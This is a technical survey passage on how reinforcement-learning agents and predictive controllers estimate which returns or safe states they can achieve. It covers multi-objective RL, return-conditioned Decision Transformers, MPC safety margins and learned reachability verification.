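Suppose the policy that maximizes apples returns (10, 0), the one that maximizes pears returns (0, 10), and a third, which is hard to learn, returns (7, 7). IPRO searches for a policy that beats (0, 0) in both quantities. If the solver fails, IPRO discards the interior of the box and stops. It then reports a maximum error of zero, although (7, 7) is on the true front and exceeds each of the two reported points by 7 in one quantity. IPRO treats the failed search as sufficient, although certifying infeasibility would require a proof that (7, 7) is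 unachievable.

A user who wanted (7, 7) would then have to settle for one of the two extremes, and the robot would bring home as much as it could of one fruit and none of the other. IPRO starts with the policies that maximize each quantity alone, so if the solver finds little else, the nearest match to a moderate target is likely to be one of them.

IPRO can sometimes correct such a mistake. If the solver later returns a vector that strictly dominates a referent for which it had found nothing, the earlier result was wrong. IPRO then goes back to that query, inserts the new vector as its result, and replays the later steps, reusing their results where it can. This only works if a later query happens to return such a vector, and in the example there is no later query.

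Röpke and colleagues tried IPRO with three learning algorithms as solvers: DQN, and two that adjust a policy directly, PPO and A2C. The table shows how far each resulting front was from the most distant optimal vector it had missed:

| Environment | PPO | A2C | DQN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deep Sea Treasure (2 quantities) | 0.0 | 0.2 | 0.0 |
| Minecart (3 quantities) | 0.66 | 0.54 | 1.11 |
| MO-Reacher (4 quantities) | 5.75 | 2.84 | 15.02 |

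In Minecart and MO-Reacher, the researchers had set τ to 10⁻¹⁵, so a perfect solver with unlimited time would have left practically no error. In MO-Reacher the box was 90 units wide in each quantity, so the front found with DQN was off by about a sixth of the range, and the one found with A2C by about 3%. The time limit on runs probably contributed to these errors, along with weak solvers. The true errors may be larger, because the researchers didn't know the true front and compared against the best vectors from all the algorithms they tested.

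### Learned rewards and limited data

Some newer methods must also learn the reward from people's preferences between outcomes. *On Generalizing Preference-based Reinforcement Learning to Multi-Objective Problems* (2026) proves that policies optimal for the learned reward are nearly Pareto-optimal for the true one, with a bound that depends on the errors in the learned reward. This protects the user from a badly dominated choice, but the policies may still miss parts of the front.

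In *Learning the Value Systems of Societies with Preference-based Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the learned policies were close to the reference front but generally not on it. That reference came from another learning algorithm, Envelope Q-learning, which was off by 11.41 in Röpke and colleagues' MO-Reacher test. Closeness to it is therefore weaker evidence that the policies are near the true Pareto front than closeness to an exactly computed front would be.

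How much data an agent needs for an accurate front is clearer when it knows the rewards and has to learn only the transition probabilities. Wang (2026), in *Near-Minimax Sample Complexity for Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning under Generative Models*, considers an agent that can query a simulator for any state and action. From one dataset, it must find a policy for every weighting of m quantities that comes within ε of the best possible weighted sum. Up to logarithmic factors, the number of samples it needs is

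(S · A · H³ / ε²) · min{S, log(em)}

where S and A are the numbers of states and actions, and H is the effective length of an episode. Halving ε takes four times as many samples, and doubling H takes eight times as many. Additional quantities are cheap by comparison: going from two to ten only about doubles the requirement.

A policy that is near-optimal for a weighting may not come close to a given target. With equal weights, for example, (10, 0) and (5, 5) score the same. But if the agent can choose randomly among its policies, the minimax theorem implies that for every achievable vector, some mixture of those policies falls short by at most ε in each quantity. The mixture may still exceed the vector in some quantities, so an aspiration agent would also need policies that keep those quantities down. A dataset analyzed only for maximization doesn't directly provide such policies.

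## Sequence models asked for returns they cannot deliver

Unlike Pareto Q-learning and IPRO, which compute a set of returns for the user to choose from, a return-conditioned policy takes whatever return the user specifies. A neural network then chooses the actions that went with such a return in its training data.

*Decision Transformer* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2021) starts from a fixed collection of recorded episodes. For every step, it calculates the return-to-go, the sum of the rewards from that step to the end of the episode. It then trains a transformer, the type of network behind language models, to predict the recorded action from the recent states, actions and returns-to-go. When the agent acts, the user supplies the first return-to-go, and the program subtracts each reward as it comes in. *RvS* (2021) describes a simpler version, in which the network receives only the current state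 and the average reward per step over the rest of the episode.

This is the subtraction rule, with the return-to-go as the aspiration. But the agent has no estimated floor or ceiling, so it never clips the request or checks whether it is achievable. The training data supply an implicit estimate instead. As Brandfonbrener, Bietti and colleagues (2022) show in *When does return-conditioned supervised learning work for offline reinforcement learning?*, a perfect network with unlimited data would take action a in state s with probability

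β(a | s) · P(g | s, a) / P(g | s)

Here g is the requested return and β(a | s) is how often the recorded agent took action a in state s. P(g | s) is the share of records from s that went on to a return of g, and P(g | s, a) is the same share among records where the agent took a in s. If no record from s has the return g, the formula divides zero by zero, and the network has to extrapolate.

The implicit estimate can be too narrow. Suppose the recorded agent picked 4 apples on the first day and none on the second in some episodes, and did the reverse in the others. A total of 8 is achievable, but no recorded episode reaches it. A Q-learner could find it because it can combine the good parts of different episodes, which researchers call stitching. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists difficulty with stitching as the central limitation of Decision Transformers. The implicit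 estimate can also be too wide if some of the recorded returns were due to luck.

### Requests above the data

Chen and colleagues plotted the returns an agent obtained against the returns requested of it, for Atari games and simulated robots. The two were highly correlated in every task, and almost equal in Pong and for two of the robots. In the game Seaquest, the agent could exceed the best return in its training data when asked to.

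Nguyen, Zheng and Grover (2022), in *Reliable Conditioning of Behavioral Cloning for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, found a less reassuring pattern. They always asked for a score of 100, an expert's return, even when most of the data came from much weaker agents. The table shows the scores on four of their nine data sets, on a scale where a random policy gets about 0.

| Data set | Plain network | Plain network, conservative training | Decision Transformer |
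|---|---|---|---|
| Half-cheetah, medium | 16.2 | 42.2 | 42.5 |
| Half-cheetah, medium-replay | −0.4 | 40.4 | 34.5 |
| Walker, medium-replay | 54.0 | 72.8 | 53.4 |
| Hopper, medium-replay | 87.7 | 87.7 | 56.4 |

On the second data set, the plain network did no better than random actions. It had learned the task, though, since it did far better when asked for returns that were common in the data. The Decision Transformer's returns instead leveled off near those of the better episodes in its data, however much more the user asked for.

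Nguyen and colleagues suspected the transformer is stable because it can ignore an unfamiliar return-to-go and still predict actions well from the states. To test this, they merged each return-to-go with the state at the same step, so the network could no longer ignore it. The modified transformer followed requests within the data's range more closely, but its performance fell quickly for requests beyond that range. So the original transformer's stability doesn't show that it has learned the highest achievable return.

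Their conservative training teaches the plain network to saturate. They raise the returns-to-go in the best 5% of recorded episodes by a random amount, so that the initial request matches or exceeds the highest return in the data, and still train the network to choose the recorded actions. They also reweight the data so that the network sees high-return episodes more often. On the first data set in the table, raising the requests alone increased the score from 16.2 to 40.7, whereas reweighting alone lowered it to 4.0.

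A simpler remedy is to clip the request to the highest return in the data, but this doesn't always give the best results. The plain network did best on one walker data set when the request was 80% of the recorded maximum, and on two others when it was the maximum itself. Returns above the recorded maximum may also be achievable. When Nguyen and colleagues requested five times that maximum in the Atari games Qbert and Seaquest, the conservatively trained network scored well above the best episode in its data.

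Subtracting earned rewards from an excessive request makes the request more unusual as the episode goes on. Suppose a robot can earn at most 1 point per step for 1,000 steps, and the user asks for 2,000. The plain network's request starts at 2 points per step, then rises to 3 after 500 perfect steps and 11 after 900. In the harvest example, a growing shortfall made the agent work harder, but these experiments provide no evidence that either network does the same. The transformer saturates, and the plain network receives requests increasingly far from those in its training data.

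### Achievable requests that the network ignores

Saturation is harmful because a network that ignores the return-to-go misses targets it could reach, not just excessive ones. Tanaka, Abe and colleagues (2024), in *Return-Aligned Decision Transformer*, tracked the return-to-go during episodes with a simulated four-legged robot. It should end at zero, but with the Decision Transformer it fell in an almost straight line to far below zero for every target they tried. The agent kept collecting reward at the same rate after reaching its target, whereas the harvest agent slowed down when it got ahead.

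Tanaka and colleagues found that the transformer's first layer gave most of its attention to states and very little to returns-to-go. Their network, RADT, processes the returns-to-go separately so that they always affect the action. With RADT, the return-to-go leveled off near zero, so this agent seems to adjust its behavior as it approaches the target.

"Return-Aligned Decision Transformer" (RADT) measured the average gap between requested and obtained returns for seven evenly spaced targets, leaving out the most extreme returns in the data. On a scale from 0 for the lowest target to 100 for the highest, the gap averaged 19.5 for the Decision Transformer and 10.8 for RADT over twelve robot data sets. RADT reduced the gap from 23.2 to 3.5 on the four-legged robot's replay data, but only from 36.9 to 36.3 on the half-cheetah's medium data. An agent that always landed exactly in the middle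 would have a gap of 28.6, so neither network had any useful control on the half-cheetah's medium data.

### When a high return was luck

Suppose an agent has a single decision to make. It can accept 2 apples from a neighbor, or enter a raffle that pays 10 apples with 10% probability and otherwise nothing. The raffle is worth 1 apple on average, so the achievable set runs from 1 to 2. In 1,000 recorded episodes, the agent chose each option 500 times, and the raffle paid out 50 times. A return-conditioned policy trained on these records behaves as follows:

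| Requested return | Matching records | Action | Expected return |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 450, all from the raffle | Raffle | 1 |
| 2 | 500, all from the neighbor | Neighbor | 2 |
| 10 | 50, all from the raffle | Raffle | 1 |

A return of 10 looks achievable because it appears in the data, but asking for it leads to the action with the lowest expected return. Asking for 0 has the same result. The network's prediction is correct, because every recorded agent that got 10 apples had entered the raffle. But the records with a return of 10 leave out the 450 episodes in which the same choice brought nothing.

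Unlike a request for a return higher than any in the data, this one leads to risk-taking. The agent would enter the raffle just as readily on the first day of a season, because it isn't gambling to make up a shortfall, as the harvest agent was on its last morning.

*You Can't Count on Luck* (Paster, McIlraith and Ba, 2022) gives an example in which an agent is asked for an achievable return but falls short of it on average. The data contain three actions in equal numbers. The first always returns 1. The second returns 1 half the time, but its average return is −2.5. The third has an even lower average and never returns 1. Two thirds of the records with a return of 1 therefore come from the first action and one third from the second. An agent asked for a return of 1 copies these proportions and averages 2/3 · 1 − 1/3 · 2.5 = −0.17. More data of the same kind can't help, because the proportions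 stay the same.

They prove that, with unlimited data and a perfect network, a policy of this type reliably achieves a goal only if knowing that an episode achieved it doesn't change the probabilities of what the environment does next. The raffle doesn't meet this condition because it pays out 10% of the time overall but 100% of the time in records with a return of 10.

Their solution, ESPER, sorts the episodes into groups and trains the policy on each group's average return instead of the recorded returns. One network assigns the groups, and a second uses them to help predict the environment's next state. Training penalizes the first network whenever its groups help the second, so the groups come to reflect what the agent did and not how lucky it was. Ideally, the raffle episodes would all be assigned a return of 1 and the neighbor episodes a return of 2, which are the lowest and highest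 returns in the true achievable set.

In the three-action example, the Decision Transformer averaged about zero at best, while ESPER reached 1.0. In a simplified version of the puzzle game 2048, where random new tiles affect the outcome, the Decision Transformer won 57% of games at best and ESPER 81%. Users could set ESPER's winning rate anywhere from about 30% to 80%. Training the Decision Transformer on all 5 million recorded steps instead of 5% of them didn't improve its results.

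Such failures were easy to overlook, since the usual benchmarks, Atari games and simulated robots, involve little or no chance.

### Conditions under which conditioning works

Brandfonbrener and colleagues prove a limit on how far a perfectly trained policy can fall short of the request. Every reward lies between 0 and 1, and an episode has H steps. The theorem has three conditions:

- From every starting state, at least a share α of the recorded episodes has the requested return.
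- In every state and for every action, the reward and the next state differ from their usual values with probability at most ε.
- The request falls by exactly the reward received, as under the subtraction rule.

The expected return is then at most

ε · (1/α + 2) · H²

below the request. In a ten-step episode with ε = 0.0001 and α = 1%, the shortfall can't exceed about 1 out of a possible 10. For the raffle, with 10 apples counted as a reward of 1, ε is 0.1 and α is 0.05. The bound is then 2.2, which says nothing, because no shortfall can exceed 1.

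The theorem covers only shortfalls, but if nothing is random, the perfect policy also avoids surpluses. It takes only actions that at least one matching record took, so after each step some record still has exactly the remaining return. At the end the remainder is zero, so the agent has hit its target exactly.

Asking a sequence model for a lower return doesn't always help when outcomes depend on chance. In one example, a good action returns 1 with 90% probability and a bad action returns 1 with 10% probability, but the recorded agent took the good action only 10% of the time and the bad one the other 90%. Each action therefore accounts for half of the records with a return of 1. A model asked for 1 chooses each action half the time and averages 0.5, although always taking the good action would average 0.9. Asked for 0, it averages 0.11. These results depend on how often the recorded agent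 took each action, as well as on the environment.

The coverage condition is hard to meet even without randomness. Brandfonbrener and colleagues construct a small deterministic problem in which the data must include a long run of rare good choices before any requested return leads to the better first action. Collecting such a run takes about 10^(H/2) episodes, where H is the number of steps per episode, or ten billion episodes when H is 20. In another test, a simulated point earned reward at a central goal and lost reward in the ring around it. The data came from a random walk, which spent more time in the ring than at the goal. Return-conditioned agents trained on it never learned to get a positive return.

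With limited data, the network's errors add to the shortfall. The bound on this added shortfall shrinks only with the fourth root of the number of episodes, so halving the bound takes 16 times as many episodes.

### How close recent methods come

Research in 2025 and 2026 has paid more attention to whether agents deliver the returns users request. Yang and Zhang (2026), in *Return-to-Go Is More Than a Number*, train their agent, Q-ALIGN DT, using a learned value function. They randomly raise or lower the requested return and penalize the agent whenever a higher request leads to an action with a lower estimated value. The penalty depends only on the order of the estimated values, not their size, which is often biased. The recorded returns still provide the scale.

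In tests that requested returns across the benchmark's whole range, the root-mean-square gap between requested and obtained scores, averaged over nine robot data sets, was 9.0 for Q-ALIGN DT, 18.6 for RADT and 21.4 for the Decision Transformer. QCS and QT, which use a value function to push for high returns, had the largest gaps, at 32.8 and 34.2. If the requests were spread evenly from 0 to 100, an agent that ignored them and always scored 50 would have a gap of 28.9. QCS and QT matched the requests less closely than that because they tend towards high-value actions whatever return the user requests.

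The same assumption helps to separate saturation from insensitivity. An agent that merely saturates hits every request up to its best score and stays there for higher ones. An insensitive agent gets its best score every time. We can calculate the gap that each pattern would produce on the half-cheetah's medium data and compare it with the measured one:

| Agent | Best score | Gap if it saturates | Gap if it is insensitive | Measured gap |
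|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decision Transformer | 42.6 | 25.1 | 29.8 | 29.2 |
| QT | 51.4 | 19.6 | 28.9 | 28.1 |
| Q-ALIGN DT | 65.3 | 11.8 | 32.7 | 12.4 |

The first two agents look almost completely insensitive to the requested return. Q-ALIGN DT seems to match the requested return closely up to its best score, and nearly all of its remaining error comes from requests it can't meet.

Doctor, the agent in *Hybrid Sequence Modeling and Reinforced Verification for Controllable Target-Conditioned Decision Making*, comes closer to explicitly estimating what is achievable. At each step, it proposes actions for many returns near the requested one, estimates each action's value, and takes the action whose estimated value is closest to the request. The chosen action's true value then differs from the request by at most the best proposal's gap plus twice the largest estimation error. More proposals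 can shrink that gap but not the estimation error. This check reduced the average error from 28.6 to 12.0 on the walker's medium data and from 12.9 to 10.4 on the hopper's.

Sequence models can also overshoot low requests. In a maze where the agent earned more the closer it was to a goal, Doctor achieved a return of 80.16 when asked for 80 and 46.85 when asked for 40, but 37.80 when asked for 10.

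These newer agents also respond differently to a request that is too high. If the request exceeds the estimated values of all proposed actions, Doctor takes the action with the highest estimate. Yang and Zhang prove that, under idealized conditions, Q-ALIGN DT approaches the highest-valued action as the request grows without limit. Both papers present this as an advantage, since users of these benchmarks usually want high returns. But an aspiration agent that works this way will maximize when its target is unachievable, whereas the Decision Transformer's behavior would have changed little.

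A model that fails to match a requested value can be dangerous when that value is a safety cost, such as the number of collisions. In *A Provable Approach for End-to-End Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Wachi, Miyaguchi and colleagues (2025) tested a Decision Transformer that takes a desired reward and a permitted cost as inputs. The model exceeded the permitted cost in one task, stayed far below it in another, and did either in a third, depending on the request.

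PLS leaves the trained network unchanged and adjusts the request. It builds on a proof that, under assumptions that include nearly deterministic transitions, the gap between requested and obtained returns is approximately a smooth random function of the request, plus a small bias. PLS therefore tries out requests cautiously in the real environment, fits a statistical model to the results, and looks for the request with the highest reward among those it predicts to be safe. A user could learn this way that asking for 10 apples brings only 1. But adjusting the request can't produce behavior that the network lacks. In the example with the good and the bad action, requesting either of the two returns in the data doesn't bring the achievable 0.9.

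## Predictive controllers: safety margins, learned reachable sets and replanning

PLS uses cautious trials to find out which requests a network can meet. A car heading for a wall cannot safely run such trials, so control engineers usually decide beforehand how far to trust an estimate of what a machine can do. Many use model predictive control (MPC). At every step, the controller uses a model to plan a short sequence of actions, carries out only the first, measures the new state and plans again. Each plan must respect limits on actions and states, such as a maximum steering angle or a minimum distance from a wall.

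An aspiration agent needs to know which returns it can still achieve, whereas a predictive controller needs to know the states from which it can stay within its limits. *Control Barrier–Value Functions under Partial Observability* (2026) calls the largest set of such states the viability kernel. An outer estimate of this kernel includes states from which a violation is already inevitable.

### Why one valid plan isn't enough

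Suppose a car drives towards a wall at 20 m/s, can brake at 4 m/s² and plans only one second ahead. At 60 m from the wall, it may plan to keep its speed, because it will still be 40 m away when the plan ends. But it needs 50 m to stop, so after that second braking can no longer prevent a crash, even though its model is exact.

*Receding-Constraint Model Predictive Control using a Learned Approximate Control-Invariant Set* (2023) defines recursive feasibility as the guarantee that, without disturbances or modeling errors, if the planning problem has a solution at the first step, it has one at every later step. Controllers usually get this guarantee by making every plan end in a control-invariant set: from each state in the set, some permitted action leads to another state in the set. After the controller carries out the first action of a plan, the rest of the plan is still valid. Adding one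 action that keeps the final state in the set gives a new plan of full length, so the next problem has at least one solution.

Any control-invariant set that respects the limits is an inner estimate of the viability kernel, because the controller can keep within the limits by staying in that set. With an outer estimate, a plan could end in a state from which every continuation breaks a limit.

Not every inner estimate is control-invariant. For example, the car is safe in every state where it is at least 60 m from the wall and no faster than 20 m/s, but from exactly 60 m and 20 m/s it leaves this set of states whatever it does. A planner whose plans had to end in this set would run out of valid plans while the car could still stop. *Parallel-Constraint Model Predictive Control* (2025) warns that a learned set may not be control-invariant either, in which case it doesn't ensure recursive feasibility.

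The simplest choice is to require every plan to end with the car stopped before the wall, but this can greatly reduce the region in which the controller works. With one-second plans, the car could never drive faster than 4 m/s, and driving at 20 m/s would require five-second plans. *Implementation of Linear Model Predictive Control* (2021) describes the same trade-off for linear systems, where a smaller final set leaves fewer feasible starting states and a longer horizon recovers some of them.

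The controller could instead require each plan to end in a state where d ≥ v²/8, where d is the distance to the wall and v is the speed. Full braking keeps the car in this set, so one-second plans are enough. But the 8 is twice the assumed deceleration, so the guarantee fails if the true deceleration is lower.

### Braking too late

A car moving at speed v that brakes at a constant rate a needs a distance of v²/(2a) to stop. Suppose the controller's model assumes that the car can brake at 5 m/s², but the true figure is 4 m/s². At 20 m/s, the controller calculates a stopping distance of 40 m, but the car needs 50 m.

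| Assumption | Full braking starts at | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 5 m/s² | 40 m | Hits the wall at 8.9 m/s |
| 5 m/s², plus 5 m to be careful | 45 m | Hits the wall at 6.3 m/s |
| 4 m/s² (correct) | 50 m | Stops at the wall |
| 3.5 m/s² | 57 m | Stops 7 m before the wall |

The car that starts braking at 45 m cannot stop in time, even if it measures its speed and position perfectly and replans constantly. After one second of full braking, it is moving at 16 m/s and has 27 m left, but needs 32 m to stop. It is still 5 m short, as it was when it started braking. Full braking keeps the shortfall constant, and gentler braking increases it.

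After that first second, the controller calculates a stopping distance of 25.6 m, which is less than the distance left to the wall. Its planning problem becomes infeasible only at 20 m from the wall, 30 m past the last point where the car could have stopped. An outer estimate therefore also delays the warning.

Replanning helps only if the controller finds the error while the target is still reachable. If the car had tested its brakes 80 m from the wall, it would have had about 30 m to spare. Similarly, news of the frost in the harvest example was useful before the second day but too late by the third.

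Underestimating the brakes is easier to correct than overestimating them, because a controller can always ease off the brake but can't exceed full braking. Suppose the controller assumes a maximum deceleration of 3.5 m/s², starts braking 57 m from the wall and aims to stop right at it. The car slows down faster than expected, so each new plan calls for slightly less braking. With 5 m left, the controller uses about 71% of full braking, and the car stops at the wall as planned.

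### Tightening the limits

Constraint tightening builds such a reserve into every plan. Suppose a robot must stay within 10 cm of the center line of a corridor. At each step, a bump pushes it sideways by up to 1 cm, and its steering removes half of any deviation from the plan. After i steps, the deviation is at most

1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + … + (1/2)^(i−1) = 2 · (1 − (1/2)^i)

The planner ignores the bumps but uses stricter limits of 9 cm for the next step, then 8.5, 8.25 and so on, never less than 8. The real robot then stays within 10 cm. Engineers call these tube methods because the possible positions around the plan form a tube. Without the steering correction, the deviation could grow by 1 cm per step, and after ten steps the planner would have no room left.

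The correction also uses up part of the available steering. If the robot can move sideways by at most 3 cm per step and may need up to 1 cm to counter bumps, then in the long run the plan can use only 2 cm. *Output Feedback Stochastic MPC with Hard Input Constraints* (2023) tightens the limits on actions in this way. Its method allows for disturbances up to a chosen probability instead of the worst case, so its recursive feasibility is also only probabilistic.

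*An Improved Constraint-Tightening Approach for Stochastic MPC* (2014) notes that protecting against the worst case can restrict the controller considerably and worsen average performance when the best plan lies near a limit. Its method guarantees feasibility through a strict constraint on the first step only, and tightens the constraints on later steps less. The set in which plans end must also withstand disturbances. *Computationally efficient robust MPC using optimized constraint tightening* (2022) describes such a set as difficult to find even when the controller's feedback rule is known.

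A safety margin covers only the errors its designer allowed for. If the controller is set to plan for a deceleration of 3.5 m/s² but a wet road permits only 3 m/s², the car starts braking 57 m from the wall and hits it at 7.6 m/s.

A controller that learns about its brakes can start with a wide margin and reduce it as measurements come in, without relying on an optimistic estimate. *Active exploration in adaptive model predictive control* (2020) requires the final set to work for every parameter value still consistent with the data. If the data put the car's deceleration between 3.5 and 5 m/s², the controller must plan with 3.5. If further measurements narrow the range to 3.9–4.2, the car can start braking at 51 m instead of 57 m.

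### Allowing violations at a price

A soft constraint lets the controller break a limit but charges it for doing so. The planner replaces x ≤ limit with x ≤ limit + s, where the slack variable s can't be negative, and adds a penalty on s to the cost. (This s measures a violation, unlike an aspiration's slack, which measures the room still available.)

Whether the controller stays within a limit depends on the form of the penalty as well as its size. Suppose x should not exceed 8, but the cost (x − 10)² is lowest at x = 10, and let s be the amount by which x exceeds the limit. With a penalty of ρ · s, the controller respects the limit exactly if ρ is at least 4, because the cost falls at a rate of 4 per unit of x at the limit. With a penalty of ρ · s², it always exceeds the limit by 2/(1 + ρ), which is about 0.02 when ρ is 100.

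Soft constraints always leave the planner with a solution. At 45 m from the wall, the car's solution is to brake fully and hit the wall at 6.3 m/s instead of 20 m/s. *Parallel-Constraint Model Predictive Control* describes the slack variable as a way to recover temporarily, in the hope that the controller can satisfy the constraint again later. That may work after a gust of wind, but it won't help the car, which needs more distance to stop than it has left.

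*FAITH* (2026) applies a similar principle to robots with learned safety estimates. Its safety filter checks another policy's proposed actions and corrects them as little as possible. If no action passes the safety test, the filter favors the one with the lowest peak harm. In tests that included a humanoid with 29 degrees of freedom, this reduced harm when safety could not be achieved.

A heavy penalty also magnifies errors in the predicted violation, as it probably did for the agent of Ávila Pires and colleagues.

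### Keeping a backup plan

A controller can also store its last valid plan. If it finds no new plan in time, it carries out the rest of the old one, which ends in a set of states where it can stay safely. This protects against a slow or failed solver and against bad suggestions from a learned policy, but not against a wrong model, because the stored plan relies on the same model. The car that assumes 5 m/s² has a backup plan for stopping from 45 m away, but it would still hit the wall if it followed that plan.

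*Adaptive Model Predictive Safety Certification for Learning-based Control* (2021) presents a method that supervises a learning controller and intervenes when its actions could be unsafe. A small final set leads to unnecessary interventions, so the method enlarges the set using earlier solutions while preserving recursive feasibility. This inner estimate grows with experience, but only by states that are justified under the method's model, whereas a Q-learner's estimate of the highest achievable return can rise because of noise alone.

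### Windup

Many simpler controllers don't plan. An integral controller adds up its past errors and pushes harder as the sum grows. This removes persistent errors but causes problems when the controller commands more than the machine can deliver.

Suppose a pump can deliver at most 10 liters per minute. Each minute, the controller adds the difference between the target and the actual flow to its command. The command starts at 10, and the target is 12 liters per minute for ten minutes, then 6. During the first ten minutes, the pump runs at its limit while the command climbs by 2 per minute, until it reaches 30. When the target drops to 6, the command falls by only 4 per minute, so the pump stays at its limit for five more minutes, an effect engineers call integrator windup.

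Anti-windup stops the sum of past errors from growing while the machine is at its limit. The controller can pause adding to the sum, cap it, or use back-calculation, which subtracts the difference between the commanded and actual output. With the command capped at 10, the flow drops to 6 liters five minutes earlier.

A cap requires an estimate of the pump's maximum output. If the estimate is 15 liters, some windup remains, and if it is 8, the controller never uses the pump's full capacity. Back-calculation from the measured output avoids this problem because it doesn't require this estimate.

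Whether windup is a fault depends on the goal. In those five extra minutes, the pump delivers 20 liters too many, exactly the amount it failed to deliver earlier. That is a fault if the flow should match the current target, but not if only the total matters. An aspiration agent under the subtraction rule aims for a total, so it should carry forward a real shortfall. Dumas's corrected rescaling agent is closer to harmful windup because it carried forward shortfalls calculated from its own low estimates instead of the rewards it had received.

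### Learning which states are safe

For the car, a short formula gives the safe states. For more complicated machines, engineers often use Hamilton–Jacobi reachability, which assigns each state a value V, the machine's smallest distance from failure if it acts as well as possible from then on. For the car, V = d − v²/8. A negative value means that failure is inevitable. If there is an opponent or a disturbance, engineers calculate V for the most harmful way it could act.

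The standard method calculates V on a grid. With 101 points per dimension, a three-dimensional grid has about a million points, but a nine-dimensional one has about 10¹⁸. *DeepReach* (Bansal and Tomlin, 2020) replaced the grid with a neural network. Bansal and Tomlin trained the network to satisfy the differential equation that defines V, starting from the end of the time horizon, where V is known, and working backwards. In a three-dimensional problem with two vehicles, the network misclassified 0.43% of the volume. It also solved a nine-dimensional problem with three vehicles after 20 hours of training. But they acknowledged that the network would inevitably make errors, so the method could not guarantee safety.

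### Choosing a margin by sampling

Lin and Bansal (2022), in *Generating Formal Safety Assurances for High-Dimensional Reachability*, correct the learned values with a margin δ. Their algorithm samples N states from the whole state space, including those that the network considers unsafe, and simulates the network's own safety controller from each of them. If some runs fail, the highest learned value among the failures becomes δ. The algorithm discards all states with values up to δ, samples N new ones from the rest, and repeats this until a whole batch succeeds. This usually takes three or four rounds. The number of samples must be at least

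N ≥ (2/ε) · (ln(1/β) + 1)

With probability at least 1 − β, at most a fraction ε of the remaining set is then unsafe. For ε = 0.001 and β = 10⁻¹⁶, this guarantee requires 75,683 samples. The method is a form of scenario optimization, which replaces a constraint that must hold in almost all cases with one that must hold in a finite number of random cases.

The car example shows why this correction excludes some safe states. Suppose the network has learned V = d − v²/10, as if the car could brake at 5 m/s². For speeds up to 20 m/s, the largest error is 10 m, so δ is 10 m. At 20 m/s, the corrected rule requires 50 m, which is the distance the car needs. But at 10 m/s it requires 20 m, although 12.5 m is enough, and even a stationary car must be 10 m from the wall. For distances up to 100 m, the correction excludes 8% of the truly safe states.

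Lin and Bansal's correction removed none of the learned safe set in a well-trained three-dimensional problem, 10% in a variant where the vehicle had to reach a goal, and 26% with three vehicles and nine dimensions. This loss comes from errors that better training could reduce, unlike the share that a simplex leaves out. When they deliberately undertrained a network, setting separate margins for groups of states with different predicted errors increased the recovered safe volume by 35%.

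A single bad failure can make the margin very large. A later paper, *Verification of Neural Reachable Tubes via Scenario Optimization and Conformal Prediction* (Lin and Bansal, 2023), therefore tolerates some failures in the sample. If k of N runs fail, Lin and Bansal choose ε so that the probability of seeing k or fewer failures would be at most β if the true failure rate were ε. In the three-vehicle problem, this raised the verified safe volume from 0.56 to 0.81 of the state space. The guaranteed safety level fell from 99.999% to 99.974%, which makes the permitted share of unsafe states 26 times as large.

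Conformal prediction, a popular alternative, sets the margin from errors on data that the network hasn't seen. Given 99 such errors, for example, the next error from the same distribution has at most a 5% chance of exceeding the 95th smallest. *Statistically Assuring Safety of Control Systems using Ensembles of Safety Filters* (Tabbara, 2025) uses this method to bound the gap between a learned safety value and what the learned policy achieves. *Conformal Reachability for Safe Control in Unknown Environments* (2026) contrasts conformal prediction with scenario methods, which often require many samples and give conservative results. But Lin and Bansal proved that the standard form of conformal prediction reduces to a scenario method, so switching to conformal prediction doesn't by itself make the margin smaller.

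Better values can help more than a better way of choosing the margin. Feng, Qiu and Bansal (2025), in *Bridging Model Predictive Control and Deep Learning for Scalable Reachability Analysis*, used a predictive controller to generate approximate values for training, in addition to the differential equation. They then verified all the networks at a safety level of 99.9%:

| System | Verified safe volume, DeepReach | With examples from MPC |
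|---|---|---|
| Vertical drone | 0% | 24.6% |
| Quadrotor, 13 dimensions | 71.3% | 93.7% |
| Race car, 7 dimensions | 0% | 76.1% |
| Publisher-subscriber system, 40 dimensions | 38.2% | 97.1% |

For the drone, the true safe set covers 26.2% of the state space, and the new method recovered about 94% of that set. A network trained only on the examples, of which there were about 10 million, recovered none of it.

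### What a statistical guarantee leaves open

These guarantees cover states drawn at random from the whole set, but a controller that brakes as late as permitted spends much of its time near the edge, where errors are most likely. If 0.1% of the set is unsafe and all of this lies in an edge region that makes up 1% of the volume, 10% of that region is unsafe. An aspiration agent with an ambitious target faces the same problem.

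The number of samples in Lin and Bansal's formula doesn't depend on the dimension, because the guarantee concerns only the unsafe volume. Finding the exact shape of a set is much harder. Liu, Tabbara and colleagues (2026), in *On the Limits of Sampling-Based Reachability*, study the set of states that a system can end up in after a time T. They point out that an estimate can cover almost all of the probability and still miss a thin, distant region. To locate every part of the set to within a distance r, the number of samples must grow roughly in proportion to

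(e^(LT) / r)ⁿ

where n is the dimension and L limits how quickly nearby states can move apart. Halving r takes 8 times as many samples in three dimensions and 512 times as many in nine. They prove that in the worst case no method based on independent samples can avoid this growth.

Formal verification can replace the statistical guarantee with one that holds for every state. *Certified Approximate Reachability (CARe)* (2025) bounds a network's error across the whole domain, which yields an inner and an outer estimate of the reachable set. *Enumeration-Guided Training of Neural Hamilton-Jacobi Safety Certificates* (2026) describes a method that shrinks the learned safe set before verification, because a conservative set is easier to verify.

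### Training the network to be cautious

*ConDR* (Givens, Johnson and colleagues, 2026) trains a network to favor pessimistic errors, rather than correcting it afterwards. Ordinary DeepReach training penalizes optimistic and pessimistic errors equally. ConDR adds a margin ε to the differential equation so that the training target is slightly below the true value. Givens and colleagues prove that the exact solution of the changed equation never exceeds the true value and is at most ε · τ below it, where τ is the remaining time. A trained network only approximates this solution, so it can still be too optimistic in places.

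In a six-dimensional pursuit problem, ConDR classified 0.06% of the unsafe states as safe, compared with 1.23% for DeepReach, but it also rejected twice as many safe states (0.65% instead of 0.32%). With three vehicles in nine dimensions, ConDR's collision rate was 4.2%, compared with 12.6% for DeepReach and 15.5% without a safety filter. The improvement was smaller against a learned adversary in the six-dimensional problem, where ConDR collided in 7.8% of runs and DeepReach in 9.8%, even from starting states known to be safe.

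Givens and colleagues also changed the vehicles' speeds after training. The collision rate stayed about the same until the relative change in speed reached about ε, then rose. A network trained with ε = 0 failed almost as quickly as DeepReach. As with the car that assumes 3.5 m/s², the margin protected against errors up to its own size, and a larger margin made the estimated set less accurate.

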